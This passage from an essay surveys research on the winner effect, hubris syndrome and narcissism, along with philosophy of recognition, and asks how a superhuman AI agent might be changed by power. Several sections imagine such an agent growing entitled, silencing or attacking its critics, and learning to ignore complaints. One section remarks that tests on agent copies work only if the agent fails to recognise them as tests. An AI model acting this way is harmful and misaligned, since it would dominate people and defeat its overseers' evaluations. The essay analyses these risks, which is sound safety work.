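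This assumes that each extra unit is worth as much as the last, which is rarely true of anything people need. A loaf of bread matters more to a starving man than to a baker with a thousand loaves. If an agent's concern for people worked the same way, even weak concern could lead it to leave them enough to live comfortably once it had plenty for itself. An agent that wanted people as admirers would have a different reason to keep them, but it might not want them to be able to leave.

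## How winning and holding power change the winner

In many species, winning a fight changes an animal in ways that make it more likely to win the next one. Biologists call this the winner effect, and many people suspect that something like it happens to rulers. The models of animal breeding leave it out because they treat a dominant animal's strength and boldness as fixed. If it also happened to an artificial agent, designers who tested the agent before it had any power could miss what it would be like afterwards.

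A run of victories isn't enough to show a winner effect, because strong animals win more often anyway. Suppose half the stags in a herd win 80% of their fights, the other half win 20%, and winning changes none of them. A stag picked at random has a 50% chance of winning its next fight. A stag that has just won has a 68% chance, because it is probably one of the strong ones, and a stag that has won five in a row has almost an 80% chance.

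### Choosing which animals win

Researchers get around this problem by deciding the winners themselves. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, male mosquitofish spent 24 hours with either a smaller male, which they could beat, or a larger one, which they couldn't. Each fish then had to swim down a narrow corridor past a cylinder to reach females. Winners were more likely than losers to reach them when the cylinder held a larger rival, but not when it held a juvenile or was empty. So the experience changed how the fish dealt with rivals, and the difference was still there a week later. But the difference may have arisen because losing made fish more timid, rather than because winning made them bolder.

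The 480 staged fish contests in *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser effects* help to separate these possibilities. If a fish had lost a month earlier, a win the day before the test made it more ready to attack, and another loss made it less ready. The previous day's result had less effect on fish that had won a month earlier.

An animal can become more aggressive when a rival retreats without a fight. In *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, Rillich and Stevenson (2011) gave inexperienced crickets two meetings with a rival that had already lost a fight and retreated from them. All 62 crickets then made the jerking movements typical of winners. When they later met one another, they fought for a median of 10 seconds, against 4.5 seconds for crickets with no experience. They can't have learned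 to fight better, because they hadn't fought anyone before. A superhuman agent would also see its rivals retreat, probably far more often than a cricket does.

Biologists have two main explanations for the winner effect, according to *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, a paper on cockroaches. Winners may raise their estimate of their own fighting ability, or they may give off a signal that discourages rivals.

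In mice, researchers have traced part of the effect of winning to particular connections in the brain. Zhou and colleagues (*Science*, 2017) used a test in which two mice meet head-on in a narrow tube and one has to back out. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* describes how repeated wins lastingly strengthened the connections from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front. When the researchers used light to strengthen those connections directly, the mice became dominant. *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior* explains that weakening the connections lowers a mouse's rank.

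So winning strengthens the pathway, which leads to more winning. Another team repeated a related part of the work in *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit*, activating prefrontal neurons with light. Their mice pushed more, and low-ranking ones tended to rise in rank, though this effect was less clear than the increase in pushing.

### Why animals don't keep getting bolder

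Here is a toy calculation with invented numbers. An animal starts with even odds, 1 to 1, and each win multiplies its odds by 1.5. After n wins, its chance of winning the next fight is

1.5ⁿ / (1 + 1.5ⁿ)

An animal's chance of winning its next fight would be 60% after one win, 77% after three and about 88% after five. With this effect, only 13% of animals would win their first five fights, compared with 3% without it.

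The calculation assumes that every win adds as much as the one before, which isn't always true. In *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly*, male olive fruit flies with two wins were more aggressive than inexperienced males but about as aggressive as males with one. Similarly, exciting neurons in the mouse thalamus helped subordinate mice compete but made no difference to mice that were already dominant.

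The effect also wears off, at a rate that varies greatly between species. Winners eventually meet other winners. If two animals have each won five fights, their odds in the toy calculation are even again, and one of them has to lose. Staying ready to fight also has drawbacks. Birds that kept their testosterone high all year would probably care less for their young, get injured more often and have weaker immune systems.

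A superhuman agent would rarely lose, so losses would rarely correct it, but its chance of winning could hardly rise. If its odds of winning are already 1,000 to 1, multiplying them by 1.5 raises its chance from 99.90% to 99.93%. The question for such an agent is whether winning would make it want more contests or care less about the losers.

### Testosterone after a match

The best-known proposed explanation for a winner effect in humans is that winning raises a man's testosterone, which makes him readier to defend his new rank, while losing lowers it and makes him more inclined to give way. The idea came from studies of male rhesus monkeys, whose testosterone rose after they won fights and fell after they lost.

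*Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2016) combined 60 results from more than 2,500 people. On average, testosterone rose by about 8% in winners and fell by less than 1% in losers, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

The results behind the average vary widely. The gap was 0.43 in studies outside the laboratory, many of them at sporting events, but only 0.08 in the laboratory. When the experimenters rigged the contest, it was 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.14. Rigging a contest is the closest human counterpart to giving a fish a small opponent, so the cleanest tests in humans provide the weakest evidence. Geniole and colleagues suggest that people may not care about a computer game in a psychology department. But an earlier meta-analysis with only 12 results found the opposite pattern, 0.38 in the laboratory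 and 0.05 in sport, which is a reason not to rely much on either pattern.

Later findings are also mixed. In *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome*, testosterone rose in men who won as individuals and fell in men who won as a team. These hormone measurements alone can't show that a person who has won will win again.

### Hubris syndrome

People who worry about the effects of power are usually concerned with slower changes than a hormone surge after a tennis match. David Owen, a neurologist who was Britain's foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979, believed he had seen high office change heads of government. In 2009 he and Jonathan Davidson published a study of US presidents and British prime ministers over the previous hundred years that described "hubris syndrome" as a personality disorder people acquire by holding power.

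They listed 14 signs. Nine overlap with existing personality disorders, including narcissistic personality disorder, which begins much earlier in life. They considered the other five unique to hubris syndrome:

- identifying with the nation or organisation so closely that its interests seem the same as one's own
- speaking of oneself in the third person or as a royal "we"
- an unshakeable belief that one will be vindicated
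- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- being so sure of the moral rightness of a plan that its cost and practicality no longer seem to matter

A leader qualifies by showing at least three of the 14 signs, including at least one of these five. The signs must appear after the leader has gained substantial power and held it for some time.

Owen (2008), in *Hubris syndrome*, singled out David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, George W. Bush and Tony Blair as leaders who had developed the syndrome. He held that it becomes more likely the more power a leader has and the longer they hold it, and less likely in people who stay modest, accept criticism or have a good sense of humour. He also wrote that the symptoms usually fade once the person leaves power.

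The evidence that these changes fade is thin. Selten (2023) supports the diagnosis in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, but knows of no systematic study of what happens to such leaders later. He adds that, according to anecdotes, their lack of self-criticism often persists.

Hubris syndrome is also weakly established as a diagnosis. *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome*, on Lord Owen's own website, reports that the psychiatrist Gerald Russell welcomed Owen's work in 2011 but thought the description might need refining before psychiatrists adopted it. Psychiatrists normally check a diagnosis by having several of them attend the same interview, and Selten points out that hubristic leaders are very unlikely to agree to one. Researchers have found that leaders with the supposed syndrome use "we" more often relative to "I". But the royal "we"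 is already on the list of signs, so this finding supports one detail of the description and doesn't show that power caused anything.

### Experiments on feeling powerful

Experimenters can make people feel powerful for a short time, though they can't randomly assign them to high office. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked participants to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. An E that looks right to the person drawing it looks backwards to anyone facing them. Participants who had been led to feel powerful were more likely to draw it this way than those led to feel powerless. In two other experiments, the powerful group was worse at taking into account that other people lacked information the group had.

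The results have not replicated well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online replication atlas, lists a failed replication by the large Many Labs 3 project. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the forehead task in person and online. One American sample leaned in the predicted direction and the others didn't. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (margin of error 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no effect.

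In *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others*, Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014) had participants write about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or what they did the day before. Participants then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. Watching an action slightly activates the brain areas used to perform it, and the researchers measured this activation using magnetic stimulation of the brain. People who had written about having power showed less activation than people who had written about someone having power over them.

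This experiment seems to lack a direct replication, and a weaker response to a rubber ball is very different from indifference to people's suffering. There is also some reason to distrust brief manipulations of this kind. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) retested a claim that feeling powerful improves people's golf, using much larger samples, and found little or no effect (*Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*).

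None of this shows that ruling for thirty years leaves people unchanged, because writing an essay about power for ten minutes doesn't give anyone the ability to fire people who disagree with them.

### Do the power-hungry rise, or does power change people?

The stags in the first example showed that selection alone can produce a record of winning. Selection could also explain why some rulers are arrogant. If only ruthless people struggle to the top, most people at the top will be ruthless even if power doesn't change them.

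Selten thinks it unlikely that selection fully explains hubris in leaders, because people who openly show contempt for others find it hard to win elections or build careers. Most hubristic leaders probably behaved well before they gained power. But ambitious people can hide their contempt for years if they need other people's votes.

That suggests another possibility, that power lets people do what they already wanted to do, without selecting or changing them. Suppose a man starts interrupting his colleagues the week after his promotion. He may always have wanted to, and now they can't interrupt him back. If he loses the job and becomes polite again, his character may have changed temporarily, or the old restraints may have returned. So even if Owen is right that the symptoms fade after people leave office, that doesn't prove power changed them. Contempt that continued long after it had started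 to harm the person showing it would be better evidence.

The cleanest test of whether power changes character would give real power to people at random. Hereditary monarchs come closest, since nobody picked them for their ambition, but they grew up expecting deference. Selten proposes following successful young politicians and business people over time, which would at least show what they were like before they gained power. Until somebody does this, the evidence for a lasting change in character comes mostly from biographies, and selection and the removal of restraints could explain many of the changes they describe.

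Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* includes a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist blames unchecked power for bad behaviour and adds that people also deteriorate without social contact. He concludes that good behaviour depends on occasional real experiences of approval and of getting caught. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, who governed Singapore for about thirty years and, in the optimist's view, "stayed pretty sane and humble".

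One such leader is enough to refute the claim that great power always corrupts, but not the claim that it usually does. Lee's critics would also dispute calling him "humble", since his government detained opponents without trial. As the optimist concedes, his power was never absolute. He had to win elections, attract foreign investors and get along with much larger neighbours. His example is evidence that some people handle a lot of power well, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could handle the power of a superhuman agent.

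All three explanations have counterparts in machines. A firm that trains ten agents and keeps the one that wins the most contracts may be selecting for ambition without knowing it. An agent's motives might change as it learns from its victories. Or its motives might stay the same and it might act on them differently once nobody can stop it, in which case preventing its motives from changing would not help.

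### Which loops a machine would have

An artificial agent has no testosterone, and its designers don't need to give it a substitute. Even if they copied the reward circuits behind human social behaviour, they could leave out hormones that rise after a victory, much as Byrnes would leave out rage. This would probably not remove much, because the human evidence for the hormonal loop is so weak.

Learned loops are harder to avoid. The mouse pathway is more worrying than testosterone because experience strengthens the connections that led to success, which is roughly what a machine that learns from rewards is designed to do. If an agent gets its way by interrupting people, and getting its way is rewarding, it will interrupt more. This requires only that the agent keeps learning from rewards after it gains power, which Byrnes expects of a brain-like AGI. Concluding that the agent would come to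 enjoy beating people in general requires a stronger assumption, since it might learn only that interrupting works in meetings.

Success can make an agent more confident through correct reasoning, without any bias. Suppose an agent has no idea how good it is at persuading people and treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After five successes and no failures, the standard calculation gives it a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of succeeding next time. This is close to the 88% that the animal in the toy calculation reached by being emboldened.

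An agent that reasons correctly can still reach false conclusions if its evidence is bad. Suppose 20 of its 100 decisions harm somebody. If every victim complains, the agent can work out that 80% of its decisions were harmless. If only one victim in ten dares to complain, it hears two complaints and may conclude that 98% were harmless. A king surrounded by flatterers has the same problem. The agent could check for itself whether a bridge was still standing, but to learn whether people minded the bridge, it would need them to be honest or would have to read their feelings some other way.

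A superhuman agent might be very good at detecting when people hide their criticism out of fear. It could compare what people told it with what they said at home, and notice that the complaints had stopped on the day it took over the police. But if it had a humanlike drive for approval, it might learn to avoid noticing its critics, because their displeasure would be unpleasant to it. Byrnes thinks people decide whether to empathise with someone or shut him out partly by which feels better.

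Byrnes's optimist hopes that designers could build an agent that stays decent without regular reminders from other people. If humans need those reminders, some mechanism in the brain must create the need, and perhaps an engineer could adjust it in the agent. His pessimist doubts this and suspects that the need has deep causes. Nobody has identified the mechanism, so the optimist's hope depends on research that hasn't been done.

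Engineers have an advantage over people who study rulers because they could experiment on copies of an agent. They could give one copy a year of easy victories and another a year of defeats, then compare their behaviour. They could also switch off learning in one copy to find out whether it behaved worse because it had changed or because it had more freedom. Such tests would be much more informative than biographies, provided that the agent didn't recognise them as tests and the simulated power resembled real power.

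### When the winner always wins

Winning might also stop being rewarding once it is certain. Most adults would get little satisfaction from beating a four-year-old at arm-wrestling, and a superhuman agent could lose interest in its rank among humans for the same reason.

How far this is true depends on how the agent learns. Byrnes describes brain-like AGI as a form of actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system predicts how much reward is coming and another part learns from the prediction's errors. In a simple version,

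surprise = reward received − reward expected

If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, winning gives a surprise of 0.5 to an agent that expected an even chance, but only 0.001 to one that was 99.9% sure of winning. More victories would therefore teach the second agent almost nothing, and the learned loop would level off.

But the agent would not necessarily stop competing. It would still expect a reward of nearly 1 for winning, and it would keep choosing to win unless something else offered more. Similarly, few people are thrilled by their monthly salary, but they would object if it stopped. A rare defeat would give the agent a surprise of −0.999, so one villager's refusal could affect it more than a thousand people giving way.

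There is little evidence that easy wins lose their effect. The crickets became more aggressive after meeting rivals that put up no fight. In people, *Comparison of clear and narrow outcomes on testosterone levels in social competition* reports no overall effect of winning or the closeness of the result on testosterone. Among participants with high levels of the stress hormone cortisol, testosterone fell by about 9% after narrow wins and hardly changed after clear ones. This result comes from half the sample, and testosterone does not measure enjoyment, but it gives no sign that people need a close contest.

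Designers could reward an agent less for winning contests it was bound to win. The agent might then leave people alone and look for harder problems, or it might try to make its contests with people less certain, for example by accepting a handicap or arming its opponents. Boredom would be more dangerous in an agent with a drive to feel feared, because it might demand something more extreme once ordinary submission stopped being rewarding.

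## Narcissism as status motivation gone wrong

Owen describes hubris syndrome as beginning only after a person gains power, but some people expect special treatment long before they have power. Psychologists call this narcissism, and many of them explain it as an unusually strong desire for status. If they are right, narcissists are the closest human example of what an excessive status drive does, though other people can still refuse and punish them.

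### Grandiosity, entitlement and vulnerability

Grandiosity is a belief in one's own superiority. A grandiose junior lawyer is sure she has the best mind in the firm. Entitlement is the sense that one deserves special treatment from other people, so an entitled lawyer resents having to queue for the photocopier. Vulnerability is insecurity about one's standing. A vulnerable lawyer broods for a week after a colleague corrects her in a meeting and may stop speaking in meetings.

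Grandiose narcissists tend to be assertive and have high self-esteem, while vulnerable narcissists tend to be anxious and have low self-esteem. According to *Translating trait to state assessment*, both types are entitled and antagonistic. So a person can feel owed special treatment without thinking particularly well of herself. Vulnerable narcissists want status too, but *Desperately Seeking Status* reports that they feel they have neither status nor acceptance.

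Narcissism here is a personality trait that everybody has to some degree, with most people near the middle of the range. Narcissistic personality disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis for people with pervasive grandiosity, a constant need for admiration and a lack of empathy. *The "Why" and "How" of Narcissism* (Grapsas et al., 2020) leaves the disorder out of its theory, and most of the research described here concerns the trait. Byrnes points out that patients with the disorder score about the same as other people on a standard narcissism questionnaire. That may be because most of the questions are about grandiosity, so the questionnaire misses patients whose narcissism is mainly vulnerable.

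Unlike a person with high self-esteem, who thinks she is worth something, a narcissist thinks she is worth more than other people. Everyone in an office could have high self-esteem, but they can't all be right that they are better than the rest. Grapsas and colleagues note that narcissism and self-esteem are usually only weakly or modestly correlated.

### Narcissism as a pursuit of rank

*Face Perception and Narcissism* summarises a 2013 proposal by Mitja Back and colleagues that narcissists use two strategies to maintain a grandiose view of themselves. One is admiration, in which they charm others and show off their talents. The other is rivalry, in which they defend themselves by proving their superiority and running other people down. The strategies may have different emotional sources. *When Alexithymia Matters* found that admiration was associated with seeking approval, and rivalry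 with feeling defective and ashamed.

Grapsas and colleagues built these strategies into a model with four steps. Suppose a narcissistic cellist wants to join an amateur orchestra. He first picks one with public concerts and plenty of solos, because they offer a chance of status. At rehearsals he watches for signs of rank, such as whose playing the conductor praises. He then judges whether he can raise his own standing or would do better to lower someone else's. Finally, he acts on that judgment: he plays something difficult during the break, or remarks that the principal cellist was flat. If he does this often enough, it becomes a habit and eventually part of his personality.

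Most people want status, but Grapsas and colleagues argue that narcissists want it more strongly, more narrowly and more rigidly. Narcissists daydream more about glory and power and care less about close relationships. They are also more likely to exaggerate their abilities, even when they know others can find out the truth.

In earlier models, narcissists mainly want to think well of themselves and seek applause because it helps them do so. Grapsas and colleagues argue instead that a grandiose self-image serves the pursuit of status, since people who believe in their own brilliance are better at convincing others of it. This may explain why such a self-image evolved, but it doesn't show what narcissists want. Whether an agent wants status or only to think well of itself matters to its designer, because it could think well of itself without an audience.

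Nikhila Mahadevan and colleagues' hierometer theory treats self-regard as a gauge of rank. In this theory, gaining respect raises grandiose narcissism, which makes people more assertive and may win them more respect. *Ego, Elevation, and Exclusion* (Jordan and Mahadevan, 2026) tested this by surveying 528 students up to three times, two weeks apart. On one questionnaire, students who felt more respected than usual were more narcissistic two weeks later, by 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra respect. On a second questionnaire, the figure was only 0.04, which could easily be chance. But students who felt more accepted than usual later scored lower on the second questionnaire, by 0.19. Respect and acceptance may therefore have opposite effects on narcissism, although no single questionnaire clearly showed both.

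### From a missed compliment to an attack

Löschner, Schoemann and colleagues (2025), in *A computational framework to study the etiology of grandiose narcissism*, simulated how a failed bid for admiration can turn into an attack. Each simulated agent has a level of self-esteem, which changes at every step:

new self-esteem = old self-esteem + response from others − leakage

Leakage means the effect of praise wears off. Each agent also expects a certain level of self-esteem and acts when its actual level falls too far below this. If the gap is small, it reassures itself. If the gap is larger, it seeks admiration or attacks another agent, depending on its thresholds for each.

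Suppose the cellist plays a solo and expects compliments, but nobody mentions it. His self-esteem is now below the level he expects, and it keeps falling as last month's praise wears off. He asks a violinist whether the hall was too echoing for his solo. Hearing that it was beautiful closes the gap between his actual and expected self-esteem, but if she says he rushed it, the gap may grow large enough for him to sneer at her playing. People usually respond badly to a sneer, so his self-esteem falls further and he attacks again. Löschner and colleagues call this a vicious cycle of rivalry. In their simulation, the cycle stopped when the agent had nobody nearby to attack.

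The thresholds depended on how the agents had learned. Agents that were praised whatever they did sought admiration when the gap passed 0.0055 and attacked when it passed about 0.058. For agents whose feedback depended on their behaviour, the average thresholds were about 0.056 and 0.11. A gap of 0.06 would therefore make the first kind attack and the second kind only seek admiration.

Success doesn't satisfy these agents for long, because their expectations drift towards what they have been getting. Löschner and colleagues compare this to drug tolerance. But they built the drift into the model, and also made attacks more likely to draw a bad response. The simulation shows that these assumptions are enough to produce large swings in self-esteem, but not that people work this way. The researchers compared it with 167 people who reported their self-esteem six times a day. The averages for groups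 with different kinds of narcissism followed patterns similar to the simulation's, but individuals varied far more than the simulation did.

### What narcissists do after an insult

*Threatened Egotism, Narcissism, Self-Esteem, and Direct and Displaced Aggression* (Bushman and Baumeister, 1998) reports two experiments in which narcissists who had been insulted were exceptionally aggressive towards the person who insulted them. Bushman and Baumeister measured participants' self-esteem and narcissism, then gave them a chance to act aggressively towards someone who had insulted or praised them, or towards an innocent third person. Self-esteem made no difference, although people once widely believed that low self-esteem causes violence. In a Newswise (1998) release, the researchers explain that narcissists mainly want to punish whoever has threatened their high opinion of themselves.

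Baumeister, Bushman and Campbell, in *Self-Esteem, Narcissism, and Aggression*, add that people tend to be more violent when manic or drunk, and that both states raise self-esteem. This is weak evidence, because mania and alcohol also make people reckless.

The connection between narcissism and aggression has held up in much larger samples. *The link between narcissism and aggression* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2021) combined 437 studies of 123,043 people and found a correlation of 0.26. If both traits follow bell curves, about 58% of people with above-average narcissism are also above average in aggression, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. The correlation was 0.29 when someone had provoked the participants and 0.12 when nobody had. Entitlement, grandiosity and vulnerability were each related to aggression. The relationship also held within the normal range of narcissism, according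 to Ohio State University's *Narcissism linked to aggression in review of 437 studies* (2021).

Experimenters can randomly assign who gets insulted but not who is a narcissist, so something else about narcissists might cause the aggression. The threat of losing seems to bring out the pattern that Back and colleagues describe. *Status, rivalry and admiration-seeking in narcissism and depression* used a rigged video game tournament and found that both rivalry and admiration-seeking increased as the game went on, and increased more in narcissists. People who scored high on dominance behaved much the same way, so the effect may not be specific to narcissism.

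### Narcissists in charge

Jordan and Mahadevan cite studies in which narcissists tended to emerge as leaders of groups, and another in which people high in the assertive side of narcissism were more likely to hold a leadership position two years later. Highly paid chief executives also tend to be more narcissistic than people in less prestigious jobs. These comparisons can't show whether narcissists become leaders or leaders become narcissistic, and the students' answers are consistent with both.

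Carlson and DesJardins followed 94 people in an ongoing discussion group and found that narcissists had high status at first but lost some of it over four months. The other members may have become less impressed as they got to know them.

### Byrnes's guess about the cause

Byrnes suggests that narcissistic personality disorder comes mainly from an unusually strong bodily reaction to other people's attention, for example when someone makes eye contact. He thinks this reaction amplifies Approval Reward, the drive to feel liked or admired. Suppose a colleague's smile is worth 1 to most people and her frown −1. Someone who reacts three times as strongly would get 3 from the smile and −3 from the frown. He would crave her attention and find her criticism very painful. Byrnes adds that someone who finds the reaction overwhelming may learn to avoid attention instead.

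He calls all this speculation, holds it with low confidence, and says most of what he knows about the disorder comes from a few blog posts, videos and podcasts. Medical Xpress' *Narcissists' behavior is driven by the pursuit of social status* (2021) offers some indirect support. It reports research by Grapsas in which narcissistic children and young adults tended to feel more pleasure when they gained status and more displeasure when they lost it. But that research concerned the trait rather than the disorder, and it doesn't show that a bodily reaction is the cause. Amplification also doesn't explain entitlement very well, since a person can badly want applause without thinking anyone owes it to her.

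### Three faults an artificial agent might have

An artificial agent could find esteem too rewarding, never lower its claim to deference whatever the evidence, or be hostile to its critics. These traits often occur together in people, but they might not in a machine. The findings about human narcissists apply to an agent only if its designers have copied the relevant social circuits, which is a strong assumption. The simulation applies more widely, to any agent that adjusts its expectations to what it receives and acts when it receives less than it expects, but designers don't have to build an agent that way.

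Suppose an agent runs a country's hospitals and its reward for gratitude is much stronger than its designers intended. It might put its effort into dramatic rescues and neglect vaccination, because few people give thanks for avoiding an illness. Its superior abilities would make gratitude easy to get, so if the reward had a ceiling, as the pleasure of eating does, the agent might soon have enough and turn to vaccination.

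If its expectations kept rising instead, being superior would strengthen its craving. The simulated agents that everyone praised had very high self-esteem, yet they kept seeking admiration and sometimes attacked others, because their thresholds for reacting to a shortfall were fixed amounts. A 1% shortfall is 0.01 for an agent that expects a level of 1, but 0.1 for one that expects a level of 10, and 0.1 is enough to set off an attack. An agent that responded to the percentage would not have this problem. Nobody knows whether a copied human circuit would respond more like an agent with fixed thresholds or one that uses percentages.

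Grandiosity in people is often a mistake. A man who thinks he is the best chess player in his club can learn that he is wrong by losing ten games to a newcomer. A superhuman agent's high opinion of its abilities would be accurate, so it would have no such mistake to correct.

A superhuman agent could still be entitled, because being better than others doesn't mean they owe it deference. A chess grandmaster can know she would beat all the beginners she teaches without expecting them to carry her bags. Some deference to the agent would be sensible, for instance when it recommends a dose of medicine. But it would be entitled if it expected people to let it choose the songs at their funerals, or treated a refusal as an offence. Testing its abilities couldn't show that such an expectation was wrong, because it concerns what people owe the agent.

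Failure can still humble people. Jordan and Mahadevan cite an experiment in which making people lose competitions lowered their grandiose narcissism temporarily. A superhuman agent would rarely lose, and if it took each success as further proof of what it was owed, its superiority would make it more entitled.

Hostility to critics is harder to predict. An agent that attacked critics only to protect its rank should become calmer once it could win every contest, because criticism could no longer threaten that rank. But narcissists in psychology experiments retaliated against insults that did them little practical harm. If they retaliated because the insults hurt their feelings, an agent with a similar reaction might attack critics who posed no danger to it.

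The agent could also learn to attack because its attacks succeed. As the simulated agents learned, they became more likely to attack again after an attack restored their self-esteem, and less likely after one failed. People often learn that attacking a critic makes matters worse, because the critic answers back and others take the critic's side. A superhuman agent could silence a critic every time, and if that restored its self-esteem, it would learn to silence the next one too.

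Designers could look for this fault while the agent is still weak. They could have people criticise its work, sometimes fairly and sometimes not, and check whether it treats those people worse in unrelated matters, such as how quickly it answers their requests. An agent that only wanted to correct an error would have no reason to treat its critics worse elsewhere.

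## The desire for recognition in political philosophy

Many philosophers have thought that everyone wants other people to acknowledge their worth, and narcissists want this to an extreme degree. Alexandre Kojève, a twentieth-century interpreter of Hegel, argued that a man who defeats everyone else can't satisfy this wish, because nobody is left whose opinion he values. If Kojève was right, no amount of praise would satisfy the wish in a being with no equals.

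### Anger, glory and self-love

In the *Republic*, Plato tells a story about Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from the harbour when he noticed some corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look at them and was disgusted with himself for wanting to. He covered his eyes for a while, but then gave in, ran up to the bodies and cursed his eyes, telling them to enjoy the lovely sight.

Plato uses the story to argue that the soul has a third part besides reason and appetite. Leontius was furious with his appetite, so his anger must have come from somewhere else. Anger doesn't come from reason either, since small children get angry long before they can reason. Plato calls this third part thymos, which translators usually render as "spirit". It normally sides with reason against the appetites. A decent man who thinks he deserves his punishment will put up with hunger and cold, but if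 he thinks someone has wronged him, he boils with anger. A note in the Perseids edition describes thymos as a power of noble anger that is reason's natural ally unless a bad education perverts it.

Later writers treat thymos as the part of the soul that desires recognition. Plato gives this reading some support, since he says later in the *Republic* that thymos loves honour and victory. But Leontius is angry at himself for falling below his own standard, and praise from others wouldn't have relieved that anger. So Plato's thymos includes anger at oneself as well as a wish for honour from others.

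Hobbes names glory as a cause of quarrel, along with competition for goods and distrust of one another. He argues that every man wants his companion to value him as highly as he values himself. If the companion shows contempt, the man tries to force a higher valuation from him by hurting him, and from others by the example. People therefore fight over a word, a smile, or an insult to their relatives or profession. Hobbes adds that a man does this only as far as he dares. A being that feared nobody could go as far as it liked, though the people it hurt for mocking it may only start mocking it in private.

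Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished two kinds of self-love. *Amour de soi* is concern for one's own survival and well-being, which a person could have even if they lived alone. *Amour-propre* is concern for one's standing with other people. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), *amour-propre* appears when people start gathering to sing and dance. Each person notices who dances best and begins to want to be noticed too.

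According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love*, readers once took Rousseau's *amour de soi* and *amour-propre* simply as the good and bad forms of self-love. Neuhouser's *Rousseau's theodicy of self-love* (2008) gives a more favourable account of *amour-propre*, which he defines as the drive for other people's esteem, approval, admiration or love. He argues that it does harm when corrupted but also opens up possibilities a solitary creature would never have. A blog post, 修行会's *Avoiding the extirpation of amour proper* (2022), quotes Neuhouser's warning that stamping it out would abolish the basis for love and friendship along with the misery.

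According to *Rousseau on Amour-Propre*, *amour-propre* is harmless when a person claims the rank of a human being among human beings, which is the best rank anyone can claim. If I claim this rank because I am human, I can't consistently deny it to you, and making you my servant would deny it. Everyone in a village can have this standing, whereas only one of them can be the best dancer. *Rousseau on Self-Love* (2009) also denies that *amour-propre* is simply the bad kind of self-love, though it holds that the line between good and bad is less blurred than many suppose. These arguments concern what Rousseau meant, and they don't establish that someone who wants to be the best dancer could learn to be content with equal standing.

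### The lord and the bondsman

G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) contains a short, very difficult discussion of two people who fight for recognition. Many readers know it through Kojève, who taught a seminar on the book in Paris in the 1930s. *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (Kojève, 1969), the English edition of his lectures, gives Hegel's text with Kojève's commentary in brackets. The text and commentary together go roughly as follows.

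Two men meet for the first time. Each is sure of his own worth but might be deluded, and he can know his worth only if someone else acknowledges it. So each wants recognition from the other, and at first neither intends to give it.

Kojève says that animals want things such as food, but human beings also want to be desired by other people, and want things because other people want them. This is why men fight over an enemy's flag, which is biologically useless. An animal's strongest desire is to stay alive, so a man shows that he is more than an animal by risking his life for something that doesn't help him survive. He also has to make his opponent risk his life, because otherwise he can't tell whether he is dealing with a person or an animal.

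If one of them dies, the survivor gains nothing, since the dead can't recognise anyone. Both survive only if one is too afraid of death to keep fighting. He gives in and becomes the bondsman, and the winner becomes his lord. The bondsman then works, and the lord enjoys what the bondsman produces. Siep (2014), in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, points out that Hegel's word for bondage need not mean slavery, though the bondsman has no rights and no contract.

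The lord fought to be acknowledged as the superior, and the bondsman now acknowledges him, but the lord regards the bondsman as an animal or a thing. Kojève concludes that the lord risked his life for "a recognition without value for him", and calls the lord's position an "existential impasse". Capturing a second bondsman wouldn't help, since the lord would despise that one too. *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* notes that Kojève considered mastery tragic for this reason.

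The bondsman has better prospects than the lord. He already recognises the lord, so recognition would be mutual if he could make the lord recognise him. His terror of death has taught him that no position in life is fixed, and his work changes the world around him. Kojève says the lord can be killed but not educated, because he has staked everything on being a lord.

Many scholars think this is a poor interpretation of Hegel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève* describes him as reading Hegel through Marx and Heidegger. Wikipedia's *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* reports that an anthology edited by Jon Stewart lists the book among works that have spread myths about Hegel, and that the philosopher Robert Pippin found its mixture of Hegelian ideas "truncated and unsatisfactory". Siep explains that some recent scholars deny that Hegel's discussion of the lord and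 the bondsman is about society or history at all. On one of these readings, the two figures are pure reason and the lower faculties inside a single mind.

These objections are most damaging to Kojève's larger claim that human history is the history of the working bondsman. The impasse has some basis in Hegel's text. Hegel calls the recognition one-sided and unequal, and he denies that the lord can be certain of himself when he faces only a dependent consciousness. The argument could also be a good one even if Hegel never meant to make it.

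### Fukuyama's two desires

In *The End of History and the Last Man*, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama (1992) built on Kojève's lectures to argue that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, because its rivals had lost credibility. A large part of his explanation is that liberal democracy handles the desire for recognition better than they did.

Fukuyama divides thymos into the desire to be recognized as an equal (isothymia) and the desire to be recognized as superior (megalothymia). Quillette's *Last Man Standing* (2026), a review of his recent memoir, quotes his view that megalothymia is necessary for any kind of human excellence but also drives "narcissists and tyrants".

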